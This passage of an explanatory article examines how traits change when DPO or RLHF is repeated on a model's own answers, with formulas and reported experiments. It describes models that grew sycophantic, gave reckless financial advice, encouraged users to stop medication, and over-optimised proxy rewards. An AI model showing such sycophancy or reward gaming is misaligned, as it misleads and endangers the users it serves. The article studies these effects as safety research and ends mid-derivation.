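# Stability of preference-optimisation methods under repeated training on a model's own outputs

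## What is repeated preference training on a model's own outputs, and when is it stable?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict text, and most then train it on preferences. A person or another program compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers of that kind more probable. In repeated training on a model's own outputs, the model writes the answers being compared, and the adjusted model writes the next ones. Each pass is called a round (papers also say cycle or iteration). Repetition could change a model's traits, meaning measurable tendencies in its answers such as flattery, length or the use of lists. A slight tendency in the first model might grow with every round, hold steady or fade. The outcome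 may depend on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate scoring model.

The question grew out of a worry about plain self-imitation, in which each model trains on its predecessor's text and nobody selects among the answers. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the possible result model collapse. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original. This happens mainly because a finite sample can miss rare events by chance, and a successor trained only on that sample cannot recover them. When they trained the small model OPT-125m for several generations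 on its predecessors' continuations of encyclopedia text, it got worse at predicting the real text, though only slightly if a random tenth of the real data stayed in the mix. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on children's stories and found that error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, but not when they were added to it. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop with no real data ends in a single outcome, while a loop that mixes real and synthetic data is safe as long as the synthetic share stays below a limit that varies with the task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and argue that the most catastrophic forecasts unrealistically assume that developers discard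 all earlier data after each generation.

Preference training adds a judge to this loop, who chooses among the model's outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that much synthetic material has already been selected this way. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, users ask for an enlargement of the one they like, and only the enlarged pictures went into the JourneyDB dataset. Choosing gives the drift a direction. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, where chance is the only source of error, a kind of answer that starts with a tenth of the probability has a one-in-ten chance of ending up with all of it and a nine-in-ten chance of vanishing, so its average share stays at a tenth. If a judge slightly favours that kind of answer,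 its share tends to rise in every round.

### One prompt, one round

The language model being trained, usually called the policy, might write two answers to the prompt "I have a job interview on Friday. How should I prepare?" One suggests rehearsing common questions. The other gives the same advice but adds that Friday is a lucky day and the signs are good. A judge, which can be a person, a scoring model, another language model, the policy itself or a fixed rule, picks one. If it picks the lucky answer, the two answers form a preference pair, with that answer chosen and the other rejected. After this is repeated for many other prompts, an update changes the policy's weights to increase the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

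The updated policy is more likely to produce a lucky answer when it generates the next pair for the same question. After a few rounds, both answers may be lucky, and the judge is then choosing between them by how lucky they are.

### From preferences to an update

Judges are inconsistent, so RLHF and DPO both begin with a statistical model of how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

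$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for how good the judge considers the answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a judge that picks one answer 60 per cent of the time corresponds to a difference of about 0.41. Because the probability depends only on this difference, adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

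RLHF estimates the hidden reward with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\phi$ the reward model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones. The policy then trains against those scores:

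$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

In this objective, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training began. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two are the same. Beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger beta allows less movement. The penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers that the reward model scores accurately and to stop it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy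 optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and adjusts the weights.

DPO follows from the same objective, whose exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so that the reward must equal $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the extra term, and fitting the result to the preference pairs gives a loss with no reward model in it:

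$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The implicit reward, $s_\theta(x,y)$, is beta times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer. It serves as the reward model's score, and anyone who has the two models can compute it for any answer. Each training step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest effect on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

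When beta is small, the penalty is weak and a mild preference can produce a large shift in one round. Suppose that the reference model gives the lucky interview answer a probability of 10 per cent and the plain one 90 per cent, and that the judge prefers the lucky one in 60 per cent of comparisons. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the lucky answer by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. Its probability rises to 14 per cent with beta at 1, 20 per cent with beta at 0.5, and 86.5 per cent with beta at 0.1. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and a perfect optimiser would give the same probabilities, so any difference in stability between DPO and RLHF has to come from limited data, imperfect fitting or the way each method samples its answers.

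### The choices that define a loop

The original DPO recipe is a single round of sampling pairs from the reference model, collecting labels and training. Repeating that round involves several choices the recipe doesn't specify, and these choices differ between papers that all use the term "iterative training".

One difference between setups is which model writes the two answers in each pair. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, draw several answers from the latest model and use the best as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, take the chosen answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the first model, before any training on the trait. The contrast in such a pair reflects every difference between the two models, including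 any unrelated to the trait.

The judge matters at least as much. Roe and colleagues use a fixed rule under which the newer model's answer always wins, to represent users who consistently like the latest version better. Chen, Liu and colleagues use the policy's own implicit reward, minus a length penalty, so the loop gets no new outside judgements after the first round of labels. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model a human judge whose tastes drift towards whatever the model has been producing. They cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions.

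Each round also needs a starting model and a reference model. Training can start from the previous round's model (continual training) or from the first model each time (restarting), in which case only the data carries over. The reference model can be chosen separately, although most loops tie it to the starting model. For example, a developer could start from the latest model but penalise distance from the first one, and the penalty would then resist movement accumulated over all the earlier rounds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) treats such choices as parameters that range from 0 to 1. One sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy, and another sets how much of the data the current policy generates.

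The answers used for training can also be more or less fresh. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines $s$ as the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Offline DPO never refreshes this model, iterative DPO refreshes it once a round, and at $s = 1$ every step uses answers from the newest weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that further DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a worse policy than training on new answers with new labels.

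The table compares these two DPO loops with the RLHF loop that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

| | Roe and colleagues | Chen, Liu and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | DPO | DPO | PPO against a reward model |
| Answers | Chosen from the latest model, rejected from the first | Best and worst of several from the latest model | Two from the latest model |
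| Judge | Fixed rule: newer wins | The policy's implicit reward, with a length penalty | A large reward model standing in for people |
| Round starts from | Latest model, or first model when restarting | Latest model | First model, latest model or a blend |
| Reference model | The round's starting model | Latest model | The round's starting model |
| Preference data | New each round | New, mixed with some of the original pairs | New, with older pairs dropped, sampled or kept |

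The table also shows why "DPO or a reward model?" is a poor question. It conflates how the policy is updated with where the preferences come from, and these can vary independently. *OPTune* (2024) describes a form of DPO in which the policy writes two new answers to each prompt in every round and a reward model decides which is the chosen one. If the reward model favours long answers, that bias reaches the policy through the labels just as surely as it would through PPO. Human labels are not the norm for DPO either. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most modern DPO uses preferences supplied by a strong language model. An experiment that compares DPO on human labels with PPO on a reward model therefore changes two things at once, and either could explain a difference in the results.

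### Three senses of "stable"

Schaeffer and colleagues complain that people who meant different things by "model collapse" disagreed about the same results. The same problem applies to stability, because a loop can be stable in the level of a trait, the true quality of its answers or their variety. Each needs its own measure.

A trait is measured by a score on test prompts. Roe and colleagues implant traits such as superstitious optimism and track them over repeated rounds, using GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer from 1 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. A rising score means amplification, a steady score means maintenance, and a falling score means decay. They count a run as amplification only if, in some round from the fourth onwards, the score is at least 15 points above that of the model that first received the trait. This threshold keeps noise in the ratings from being counted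 as growth, but a trait that gained three points a round would not count as amplified until the fifth round.

True quality is harder, because the training signal is only a proxy for it. Over-optimisation is the case in which the score under optimisation keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. To observe it, researchers need a second measure that the training never touches. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that measure is a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement, and its score after reinforcement learning follows the curve

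$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the model before optimisation and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend, among other things, on the size of the proxy reward model and its dataset. Quality climbs, peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. By the time $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the entire gain has gone. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, so a loop that gathers new labels each round may shift the peak as it goes.

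DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of beta, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The same curve fitted their results. With the looser penalties, the models were at their best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of a single pass.

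A standard measure of variety is entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible answer. Entropy is zero when the model always gives the same answer and highest when all answers are equally likely. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so experiments use estimates such as the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations the model has as it writes.

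These measures can move independently, as the interview example shows. The lucky answer starts at 10 per cent, with an entropy of 0.33. One round at beta 0.5 doubles its share to 20 per cent and raises the entropy to 0.50. When the share reaches 86.5 per cent, the entropy is 0.40, still above its starting value. A trait that starts out rare adds variety as it spreads and only later crowds out the alternatives. Roe and colleagues saw something like this in their DPO runs, where the branching factor at first rose along with the trait. Variety can also shrink while a trait stays constant. For example, a model could hold a flattery score of 50 through ten rounds while its ways of paying a compliment fell from a hundred to one.

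Quality and variety can even pull against each other by construction. Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop in which a judge with fixed tastes picks one of $K$ answers and the next model learns to imitate the picks, an arrangement that over many rounds acts like RLHF with an ever weaker penalty. They proved that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}},$$

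where $t$ numbers the rounds, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance and $r_*$ is the highest reward within the first model's reach. The guaranteed improvement in each round is proportional to how much the answers still differ in reward. Improvement uses that difference up, and in the limit the variance is zero and only top-reward answers remain. Whether the model then repeats itself depends on the judge. If many answers tie for the top, the model keeps all of them, in the same proportions as at the start. A judge with a single favourite leaves exactly one, and if the favourite reflects some quirk of the judge, true quality can fall in the same rounds in which the reward climbs to its maximum.

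## Does an implanted trait grow when DPO is repeated on the model's own answers?

An implanted trait usually grows when DPO is repeated on the model's own answers, as long as each round continues from the previous round's model. When Roe and colleagues tested this with four traits, three clearly rose, in some runs to an extreme. Scores stayed almost level when every round restarted from the first model. Growth was also rare when the researchers used plain imitation, with no preferences involved. This is why the paper's title includes the word "idempotent", which describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

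### Implanting a trait and scoring it

The seven traits range from dangerous to odd. Misalignment here means reckless advice, mostly about money, such as telling someone to put their whole bonus into one start-up. Misanthropy is contempt for people, hopelessness is despair about one's own abilities, and sycophancy is praise for whatever the user proposes, even replacing all their books with rocks. A "lucky" model claims to see good omens everywhere, and a "bliss" model talks like a mystic ("the Spiral sees all"). The last trait, NVIDIA bear, is pessimism about one company's shares, but the judge scores it as general caution because such a narrow opinion would probably not survive many rounds. Roe and colleagues deliberately made the examples that implant these traits extreme, because more realistic set-ups had produced no growth and they wanted conditions that favoured it.

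Each model answers 12 prompts that leave room for the trait without asking for it, such as "I have a job interview tomorrow. Any advice?" GPT-4o-mini then rates the answers for the trait and for coherence. Each score is an average of the numbers the judge might have written, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, the score is about 75.6. This reduces some of the noise in the judge's ratings, but 12 prompts are still very few. A complete change on only two of them would move the average by about 16 points, enough to pass the 15-point threshold for amplification.

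### The DPO loop

The DPO experiments use Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. They run as follows.

1. The first model answers 100 prompts from the trait dataset. DPO trains it to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, which gives the seed model.
2. The latest model and the first model both answer a new set of prompts about everyday dilemmas. Depending on the run, there are 40, 80, 120 or 160 prompts.
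3. The latest model's answer counts as chosen every time, and the first model's as rejected.
4. DPO makes one pass over these pairs, starting from the latest model and using that same model as the reference. The result becomes the latest model, and the loop returns to step 2.

Each update uses two pairs, so a round has only 20 to 80 updates. Beta ranges from 0.025 to 0.4, so the strongest penalty is 16 times the weakest.

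The trait dataset is used only in step 1. After that, the model is trained on the trait only to the extent that its own answers show it. In the lucky and bliss runs, the trait scores start at about the first model's level, so the 100 implanting pairs had hardly any visible effect. This makes the later growth more striking, because a tendency too faint for the judge to detect was enough to start it. However, these runs could hardly have shown decay, because the scores had almost no room to fall.

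### Which traits grew

Bliss grew the most, with little loss of coherence in the answers. The lucky trait also grew over a wide range of settings, and in its main set of runs, every run with 80 or more pairs a round met the definition of amplification. Misanthropy grew moderately. Misalignment hardly changed, though Roe and colleagues think more pairs or more aggressive settings might have raised it. They call the effect "reliable" but give no overall count of amplified DPO runs.

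The paper's DPO section reports no experiments on hopelessness, NVIDIA bear or sycophancy. Of the traits, sycophancy seems most likely to grow in a loop driven by user feedback, since people may well prefer answers that agree with them. The researchers have elsewhere listed it among the traits that continual DPO amplifies, but until they publish results, the case that it grows under this loop rests on analogy with the other traits.

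How much the trait grows depends on the training settings. Higher learning rates made it grow more but also left the models quite incoherent. Small changes to the settings mattered much less than they did under imitation.

### Growth against coherence

An implanted trait would be less dangerous if it could grow only by damaging the model, because someone would notice. Roe and colleagues found such a trade-off, which they call a natural deterrent. It was severe under imitation. One model with the "lucky" trait reached roughly the maximum score, but most of its answers were strings of lucky emojis. A version of Llama-3.3-70B with the "hopeless" trait got stuck repeating apologies.

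DPO partly escaped the trade-off. In the lucky runs, the coherence rating mostly stayed high. It dropped sharply in three runs that combined plenty of data with a weak penalty: one with 120 pairs a round and a beta of 0.025, and two with 160 pairs a round and betas of 0.025 and 0.05. But the rating misses a change in sentence length. By the fourth round of the most closely examined DPO run, the average number of characters per sentence had collapsed. A bliss model comforting an anxious user wrote "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." and continued in similar fragments. The judge may find this coherent, but a developer who read a page of it would probably not release the model.

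The deterrent is weakest where it is most needed. When sycophancy grew under imitation, the answers became templates of praise but stayed fluent on the surface, so a check for broken prose would not have caught them. The models encouraged users who planned to max out their credit cards or stop taking their medication.

Variety offers another way to look for damage. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define the branching factor as the exponential of a model's average entropy per token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Roe and colleagues estimate it by sampling five answers, $y_1$ to $y_5$, to a prompt $x$. For each answer they compute

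$$u_i = -\frac{\log p(y_i \mid x)}{T_i},$$

where $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in it. The less probable the model's own words were, the larger $u_i$ is. The estimate is $e^{\bar{u}}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the five values.

Training of this kind normally narrows a model's output. Yang and colleagues found that instruction-following and preference training together cut the branching factor two- to fivefold, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. In the lucky DPO runs, the branching factor rose with the trait, and it fell sharply only in the three runs that lost coherence, after the second or third round. So the trait did not spread by the model settling on one stock answer. However, the branching factor is measured token by token and captures little about meaning. Ten answers could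 all promise good fortune and still have a high branching factor if their wording was unpredictable.

### Restarting each round

In the restarted version, the latest model still writes the chosen answers and the first model writes the rejected ones, but DPO starts again from the first model. The lucky and misanthropy traits stayed close to their levels in the first model.

Roe and colleagues tested whether this result held under more aggressive training. In the standard runs, the learning rate shrinks over each round. Holding it constant raised the lucky score slightly. Rates up to 30 times higher produced little growth and mostly incoherent models. The trait amplified only when they combined a constant rate with a large set of pairs each round, and even then the score stopped rising after the second round, whereas scores in the continual loop kept rising until they reached the maximum.

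The restarted results are good evidence that restarting stops the growth in this set-up, but they don't show why. Restarting changes both the starting weights and the reference model. No run started from the latest model while penalising distance from the first, so either the fresh weights or the fixed reference could be stopping the growth. The restarted results also cover lucky and misanthropy but not bliss, the trait that had grown most.

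Another variant changes where the rejected answers come from. In the main loop they always come from the first model, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers widens as the latest model moves away from it. Roe and colleagues instead took them from the model one round older than the one that wrote the chosen answers. Lucky still grew reliably, so one round's difference between the models was enough, even in early rounds, when their trait scores were almost the same. Roe and colleagues' explanation is that DPO pushes the model away from the older answers and towards the newer ones, so the trait should grow whenever the newer model expresses it more. The answers can differ in this way before the difference shows up in scores on 12 test prompts.

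### Imitation, with and without restarts

The imitation experiments test whether traits can grow without preference training. In the standard version, called supervised fine-tuning, a fresh copy of the first model learns to reproduce its predecessor's answers to everyday questions, then writes the answers for the next copy. Traits mostly faded or held steady, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. A lucky trait implanted with 24 examples grew when each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 examples it decayed to almost nothing by the sixth round.

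With more data per round (250 or 1,000 answers), the bliss score stayed roughly constant rather than growing, and with enough examples to implant the trait, it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Each copy learned the trait about as strongly as its teacher showed it.

A separate set of experiments used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate how AI-written web pages enter later models' training data. The models wrote documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition, and fresh copies were trained on those documents. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents a round and held steady or faded with 50.

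Roe and colleagues then reran chat-imitation settings with new random seeds, which change the answers a model samples and the course of its training. When they kept the original seed model, the trait amplified in 43 of 170 reruns. When they implanted the trait afresh, it amplified in 1 of 170. Of the 43 cases, 36 came from the 60 reruns with hopelessness and 7 from the 110 with all other traits.

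The one in 170 partly reflects failures to implant the trait at all, so it doesn't prove that growth was a fluke. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 implanting examples raised the seed model's trait score from about 5 per cent to about 40, and two more examples raised it above 80. The researchers had tuned the number of examples to fall within this steep range. With a different random seed, the new model often never picked up the trait, so the loop had nothing to amplify. Under DPO, by contrast, trait scores did rise in seed models that began close to the untrained level.

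Imitation might also compound if training continued from the latest model. The researchers tested this for both kinds of imitation, and the table shows the results alongside those for DPO.

| Training | Each round restarts from the first model | Each round continues from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Lucky and misanthropy stay nearly level, except under one aggressive setting | Bliss, lucky and misanthropy grow; misalignment barely moves |
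| Imitating chat answers | Growth is rare and fragile; hopelessness amplified in 20 of 30 reruns with the seed model kept | Hopelessness amplified in 16 of 30 such reruns |
| Imitating documents | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No clear growth |

Continual training alone doesn't explain the DPO result. Hopelessness grew about as often with restarts as without. Continual training on documents produced no clear growth in the same Qwen model used for the DPO runs, and DPO with restarts mostly produced none either. In these experiments, steady growth needed both preferences and continual training.

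### What the fixed rule leaves open

The table can't separate the effect of DPO's formula from the effect of training on a consistent preference, because only the DPO loop has a preference, and it always points the same way.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute separated the effects of selection and imitation, but over only one round of training. They trained models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, then counted how often the models also confirmed wrong ones. When a model trained on a single unselected answer of its own to each prompt, this form of sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points. When it trained on whichever of three answers it had assigned the highest probability, sycophancy rose by 4.2 points. When it revised its answers and trained on the revisions, sycophancy rose by 7.8 points.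 Sycophancy also increased when an outside reward model picked the answers to imitate.

Selecting or rewriting answers can strengthen a trait even when training involves no rejected answers. The result for unselected answers also supports the finding that imitation alone seldom amplifies a trait. Results varied widely between runs, so the evidence for selection is weaker than the averages suggest. Across the methods that Africa and Mani tried, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but hardly rose in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Continual DPO made traits grow in a model that had already been trained to follow instructions.

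Rejected answers seem to add a good deal. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the training of OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. They measured how often the model gave up a correct answer to a factual question when the user objected. The rate rose from 12 per cent before OLMo's single stage of DPO to 32 per cent after it.

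Half of the preference pairs in that stage came from a fixed rule much like the one in the trait experiments. The large Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. After training on these pairs alone, a model gave in 35 per cent of the time. When Blank and colleagues used the same algorithm but swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were always chosen, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

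They then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers. The best predictor of a trained model's sycophancy was the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates, which accounted for 76 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$). Training a model to imitate only the chosen answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from contrasts between good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

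This closely fits the explanation of the two-rounds-back variant. DPO transfers the difference between the model that writes the chosen answers and the model that writes the rejected ones. That difference need not be visible in any single answer. The OLMo pairs contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a user, and the chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for the trait had little effect. A faint trait spread over many answers could therefore start a loop before any test detected it.

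The parallel has limits. Blank and colleagues ran only one round, and their writers were not earlier versions of the model being trained. They also needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the full effect, whereas the repeated loop used at most 160 a round in its main experiments. By the later rounds of that loop, the trait was plainly visible in the chosen answers, and the model may simply have learned it from them.

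Their results suggest that choosing answers by which model wrote them has a stronger effect than having a judge read them. In the other large group of OLMo pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. Training on those pairs alone had less than half the effect of training on the full dataset. A judge of this kind also chose all the pairs for Tülu 3, another openly documented model, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. Sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models. Mixing answers from many models probably dilutes the distinctive traits of any one of them.

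The loop that made bliss and lucky grow has no such dilution, because it has no judge. It always treats the newest answer as the preferred one, even if that answer is worse or the trait has become absurd. Roe and colleagues accept that real users might stop preferring the latest version once a trait became extreme. The rule also reinforces differences unrelated to the trait. If the newer model happens to write shorter sentences, DPO will shorten them further, which may be why the sentences collapsed.

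The experiment shows that continual DPO compounds a preference that keeps favouring the model's own latest behaviour. It does not show that DPO amplifies traits in general. It also can't show whether DPO is worse than RLHF in this respect, because no run trained a reward model. A reward model trained on the same pairs might well give higher scores to whatever distinguished the newer answers, and PPO would then push the policy in the same direction.

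### From the experiment to deployed models

Roe and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small, with small datasets, single-turn prompts and two families of models. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, but the DPO runs they report used only the four-billion-parameter Qwen. They warn against comparing scores between traits, so the ranking from bliss down to misalignment is rougher than it looks. They also chose vague, open-ended prompts that give a trait plenty of room to appear, and suspect that this made growth more likely.

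Some real training resembles the loop. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)* describes six rounds of preference training at Meta. In each round, the developers collected new preferences by showing annotators answers from two different models, and DPO used only the latest batches. However, the annotators read the answers before choosing, so the newer model's answers were not preferred automatically. The annotators may still have favoured a trait such as warmth or confidence in round after round. Roe and colleagues worry about this case, and they advise developers to track undesirable traits that are popular with human raters, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

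They also advise limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. The cleanest approach would be to restart from the first model every time, but they doubt that developers would do this, because it would prevent cumulative improvement and limit how far a model could specialise through continued learning. As a milder remedy, they propose experiments that alternate DPO with supervised training on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset, which might reverse small changes in the model before they add up. Commercial pressure favours more frequent updates. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described a reinforcement-learning system that uses people's interactions with its current model to produce a new version every five hours.

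## Why does repeated DPO compound, and why can restarting stop it?

Repeated DPO compounds because each round usually penalises movement away from the previous round's model, so the movement from earlier rounds is not penalised and the new round adds to it. Restarting discards that earlier movement, so a single round has to rebuild the whole trait from the first model before it can add anything. Whether this happens depends on beta and on how far the training gets. The mathematics of ideal training accounts for the growth that Roe and colleagues saw in continual training, but it also predicts growth in their restarted runs that mostly did not happen.

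### A constant reward and a moving reference

The simplest case is a judge whose tastes never change, described by a fixed reward $r$. Let $\pi_0$ be the first model, and let each round take the latest model as its reference. Applying the exact solution of the penalised objective round after round gives

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \ldots \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta},$$

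where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling, so that the probabilities add up to one". So $T$ rounds at a given beta have the same result as one round at beta divided by $T$. If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, every round has the same solution, $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, and repetition changes nothing after the first round.

In the interview example, each round at a beta of 0.5 multiplies the lucky answer's odds by 2.25. Over five rounds, its probability rises from 10 per cent to 20, 36, 56, 74 and finally 86.5 per cent, the same probability that a single round at a beta of 0.1 produced. With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 20 per cent after the first round, however many rounds followed.

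This derivation applies to any method that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty. An RLHF loop that runs PPO against a fixed reward model therefore compounds in the same way if it resets the reference to the current policy each round.

He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general version in which each round has its own reward and the exponent is the sum of these rewards divided by beta. They point out that such a loop resembles a proximal point method, an optimisation technique that penalises each step for moving away from the previous step's result. The penalty affects how fast the method moves but not where it ends up, so a developer who chooses a large beta as a precaution slows the drift but still gets the same amount after enough rounds.

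Because the rewards add up over rounds, whether an error in the judge persists matters more than how large it is. Errors that vary at random from round to round partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The total from a constant bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After 25 rounds, a constant bias adds up to 25 times its single-round value, while a random error of the same size typically adds up to about five times.

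Some developers want this accumulation. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) train models that answer questions about images, in three stages from easy preference pairs to hard ones. They reset the reference between stages, which returns the penalty to zero, and derive the same sum of rewards. They object to a fixed reference because the first model may give almost no probability to the answers that the hard stage is meant to teach, so the penalty for learning them can become enormous. That is a good reason to reset when the new behaviour is a skill, but resetting also removes a safeguard against learning unwanted traits.

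### Preferences that come from two different writers

The loop in the trait experiments has two writers instead of a judge with a fixed reward, but it is still possible to find the reward that such data imply. Let $p$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $q$ the distribution of rejected ones, and consider two particular answers, $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ as the chosen answer and $b$ as the rejected one with probability $p(a)\,q(b)$, and the opposite order with probability $p(b)\,q(a)$. Among pairs made up of these two answers, $a$ therefore wins with probability

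$$\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(a)\,q(b)+p(b)\,q(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}\right).$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log(p/q)$. An answer has a high reward if the first writer is much more likely than the second to produce it, whether or not the answer is good.

The next step is to find the policy that minimises the DPO loss on these data. Let $m$ be the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$. The two orders contribute

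$$-\,p(a)\,q(b)\,\log\sigma(m)\;-\;p(b)\,q(a)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

to the loss. The derivative is zero when $m$ equals the logarithm of $p(a)q(b)$ divided by $p(b)q(a)$, which is the difference in $\log(p/q)$ between the two answers. An implicit reward of $\log(p/q)$, plus any constant, satisfies this for every pair at once. Since the implicit reward is also $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the exact optimum is

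$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

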